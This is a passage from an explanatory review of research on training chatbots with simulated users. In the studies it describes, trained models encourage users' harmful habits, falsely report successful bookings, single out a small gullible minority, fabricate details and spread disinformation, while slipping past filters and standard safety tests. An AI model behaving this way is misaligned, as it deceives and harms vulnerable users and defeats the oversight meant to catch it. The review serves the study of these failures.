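Some developers fit the simulator to logs first. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) starts from 636 million recorded reactions by 2.5 million users of a platform. It trains a language model to predict how a person with a given history will react to the next item, then freezes the model and uses it as a source of rewards. The model is close to an ordinary reward model, except that it predicts a particular person's reaction. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) has the simulator produce a satisfaction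 signal with each message and tries that signal as the assistant's reward. Assistants trained with its simulators had the highest average scores on a checklist for good answers, but that test involved no real users.

### Four settings and what the chatbot learned

Williams and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that Meta had trained for safety. They optimised it in four settings, using about 128,000 different opening situations written by another language model.

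| Setting | The simulated user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a ticket or a room, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
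| Politics | Asks about a politicised topic | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. In each round, they treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, updated the model, and collected new conversations with it.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one example, a simulated pharmacist considers selling medication from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot calls the plan clever and explains how to avoid notice. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

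One can object that the set-up made this behaviour likely, because the booking tool always failed and simulated users who took the harmful action had a good experience and rated the chatbot highly. Williams and colleagues concede that these features are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible situations, not to measure how often it would. The researchers arranged for harmful replies to score well, so it isn't surprising that those replies were the best strategy. It is more surprising that a safety-trained model found them so quickly by random sampling, since it almost never wrote such replies in most of the settings.

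### When 2 per cent of users are open to manipulation

For therapy talk, Williams and colleagues also tested a more realistic mix of users. Some were "gameable", meaning they could give harmful replies good ratings. Their profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other profiles described independent people. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

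The formula for the optimal policy helps explain this, because it does not depend on how often a context occurs. If the context shows that a user is gameable, the best reply to that user is the same whether such users are common or rare, and having few of them only slows learning.

The training method can partly make up for the rarity of gameable users. The published algorithm picks the highest-rated sixteenth (6.25 per cent) of conversations as positive examples. If every conversation with a gameable user were picked, the 2 per cent would supply 32 per cent of those examples.

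The chatbot learned to target gameable users even when nothing described them as gullible. In one variation, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to target the red group faster than it had when the description said "gullible". Williams and colleagues suggest that the word may have made the model more careful. In another variation, both groups had identical opening messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

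Williams and colleagues also use the 2 per cent result to answer the objection that their simulated users are unrealistic. They claim only that a small minority of people would plausibly reward harmful advice. This is a good reply as long as the minority is easy to recognise. Suppose encouragement raises the rating by 2 points with a gameable user and lowers it by 4 with anyone else. Encouragement then raises the expected rating only if the user is more than two-thirds likely to be gameable. If 2 per cent of users are gameable, a cue has to be more than 98 times as common among them as among the others to push the probability above two-thirds. The written profiles provided a cue that strong, but the variations with different cues used an even mix of the two groups. A real chatbot might find strong cues in its stored memories of a user, but the experiment doesn't show how often.

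### Safety data, filters and standard tests

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by adding examples from two publicly available safety data sets to the training data. Even when these examples made up 75 per cent of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

Next, they used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove harmful conversations before each update. They tried several versions of the filter, including a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In therapy talk and politics, it removed most of the bad examples, yet the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones. In booking, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead. This happened even though the filter had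 access to the hidden error and its instructions listed concealing errors as an example of deception.

Standard tests mostly missed the problem. Scores on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity often stayed the same even when training had used only gameable users. When 2 per cent of the users in training were gameable, the chatbot's scores did not differ from the original model's. Adding safety data improved the scores without removing the harm. The benchmark questions don't come from users with gullible profiles, so they don't trigger the behaviour. Reading real conversations is more promising, but a random sample of 100 would include only two gameable users on average. It would include none 13 per cent of the time.

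GPT-4o-mini also measured most of the harmful behaviours, so a manipulation it failed to detect would pass the filter and count as harmless in the results. The true rates after filtering may therefore be higher than reported.

### Competing for buyers, voters and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over a simulated audience in three tasks. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each pair of messages, GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members, who each read both messages, wrote down their thoughts and chose one.

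El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. Text feedback also trains it to predict what each audience member thought:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\pi(m_w\mid a) - \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{20}\log\pi(t_i\mid a,m_1,m_2)$$

Here, a is the source text, m₁ and m₂ are the two messages with the model's reasoning, m_w is the winning message, t_i is what audience member i thought, and λ is 1. The second term uses information that a plain vote discards, such as which part of a pitch someone found convincing.

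The abstract reports that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing. It also reports that in elections a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric, and that on social media a 7.5 per cent increase in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation and 16.3 per cent more promotion of harmful behaviour. The gains in sales, vote share and engagement are percentage points above an even split, so a gain of 6.3 means that the trained model beat the untrained one in 56.3 per cent of contests.

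The sales and election figures combine different runs. The run that gained 6.3 points in sales had 5.7 per cent more misrepresentation. The run that gained 4.9 points in elections had 26.2 per cent more disinformation and 8.5 per cent more populism. The social media figures all come from one run. The table gives the results for text feedback in per cent.

| Task and harm | Qwen: win rate | Qwen: harmful messages, before and after | Llama: win rate | Llama: harmful messages, before and after |
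|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 50.5 | 0.9 → 1.3 | 55.9 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Elections: disinformation | 53.0 | 5.7 → 7.2 | 54.9 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Elections: populism | 53.0 | 26.7 → 29.9 | 54.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Social media: disinformation | 57.5 | 1.7 → 4.8 | 52.4 | 7.8 → 5.5 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 57.5 | 1.6 → 1.9 | 52.4 | 1.0 → 1.4 |

Nine of the ten harm rates rose, but most are low and the changes are small. Each test used 1,024 source texts, so the number of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49. That increase is well beyond what chance would produce, but none of the others clearly exceeds chance on its own. El and Zou's reported standard deviations cover only variation between repeated runs of the judge, not variation from the sampling of texts.

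GPT-4o judged each message by answering one yes-or-no question. For disinformation, it checked whether the message contained any number or quantitative claim missing from the prompt. This test catches a post that raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, but it also flags true figures that were not in the prompt and misses lies without numbers. For populism, GPT-4o checked for charged phrases such as "take back".

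El and Zou checked 20 messages per question by hand. The judge's labels matched theirs well except on unsafe encouragement, where it missed 4 of 10 cases. For misrepresentation, it wrongly flagged none of the ten clean messages. But a judge that wrongly flags a tenth of clean messages would also pass that check about a third of the time, and the misrepresentation rates in the experiment were only 1 to 3 per cent.

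The models invented details even though their prompts included instructions to stay faithful to the source, and El and Zou take this as evidence that such instructions are a fragile safeguard. The prompts also included instructions to get the most likes or write the most compelling speech. In El and Zou's definition of the contests, the audience sees only the messages, so an invented detail can win votes but can't lose any for being false. For example, one pitch described a watch case as silicone although the product description didn't mention the material. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications.

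The harms also depended on who was in the simulated audience. The original audience members had short biographies, including one for Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou described people by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, text feedback produced larger average gains in all three tasks. Averaged over both models and methods, misrepresentation still rose by 18 per cent and populism by 19 per cent, but disinformation in elections didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell by 6 per cent. A model can therefore learn to win these contests without producing all of the harms reported in the paper's abstract.

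*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) also supports the general finding. It reports that misaligned behaviour emerged when reinforcement learning rewarded only persuasion, without any instruction to misbehave, and that safeguards could reduce it.

### Are simulated people easier to fool?

El and Zou answer this objection with a test in which 38 people compared sales pitches from Llama before and after text feedback. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 per cent, close to the 55.9 per cent found with simulated audiences. El and Zou put the probability of such a result by chance at about 0.00016, but their calculation treats every choice as independent, even though 19 people judged each of the 49 pairs. If judgements of the same pair had a correlation of 0.1, the probability would be about 0.02. The test is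 decent evidence that the gain in persuasiveness carries over to people, but it doesn't show that people reward misrepresentation, because El and Zou did not compare honest pitches with misleading ones.

Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about whether the models' answers were correct. Research on flattery also suggests that the simulated reactions are partly realistic. According to *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted an AI more when it fully affirmed their opinions.

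In other respects, simulated users are a poor match for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators complete the same 165 customer-service tasks with the same AI agent. GPT-4o, one of the simulators, was polite in 49 per cent of its messages, compared with 15 per cent of people's messages, and the simulators pushed back less when something went wrong. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulators.

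GPT-5.1 also overrated how human the agent seemed and how willing people would be to use it again. Willingness to use the agent again is the judgement closest to retention, so a developer who trained on simulated ratings of it would start from a biased reward. The bias would cancel out in training if it were constant, but it may not be.

More detailed instructions didn't solve the problem. When Zhou and colleagues told a simulator in a small trial to imitate the human habits they had found, its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing.

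Simulated people can be too easy to persuade in some ways and too hard in others. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found that a language model given a plain prompt responded too strongly to a naive persuader. But *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that models give too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. The models' agreement with people about which arguments change minds was 0.08 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If used for training, such an audience could therefore overstate the appeal of false expertise and understate the appeal of emotional manipulation.

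### Grounding the simulator in real behaviour

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much a simulator's realism matters for training. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with GRPO, changing only the simulator that wrote the user's messages. Two other language models judged the conversations and supplied the reward. Then 283 people compared the resulting assistants.

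Suh and colleagues trained an assistant with two kinds of simulated user. Training with a model told to play a user raised the reward but had no detectable benefit for real people, who preferred the trained assistant to the original 50.6 per cent of the time (± 4.2). With a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages, people preferred the trained assistant 58.1 per cent of the time (± 3.8). On a benchmark of real requests, a larger fine-tuned simulator improved the assistant further, but a larger role-playing one did not.

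These results seem to conflict with those of Zhou and colleagues, who found that four simulators fine-tuned to act like people resembled real customers less closely than the best general models did. They attribute this to the fine-tuned models struggling to follow complicated role-play instructions. Suh and colleagues used open conversations with simpler goals, so a simulator that works well for one product may be a bad choice for another. Suh and colleagues also found that an assistant trained with a role-playing simulator did much worse when paired with the fine-tuned simulator. Developers can use this comparison as a warning sign before they test on people.

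Researchers can also correct a simulator's reactions after running it. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson (2026) applied the logic of the surrogate index to simulated reactions in Upworthy's headline tests. The language model's raw outputs recovered only 39 per cent of the headlines' effect on people, but calibrating them against human results closed the gap. Like any surrogate index, the calibration may fail once a policy has learned to write headlines for the simulated reader, so a company would have to keep testing some of the new headlines on people.
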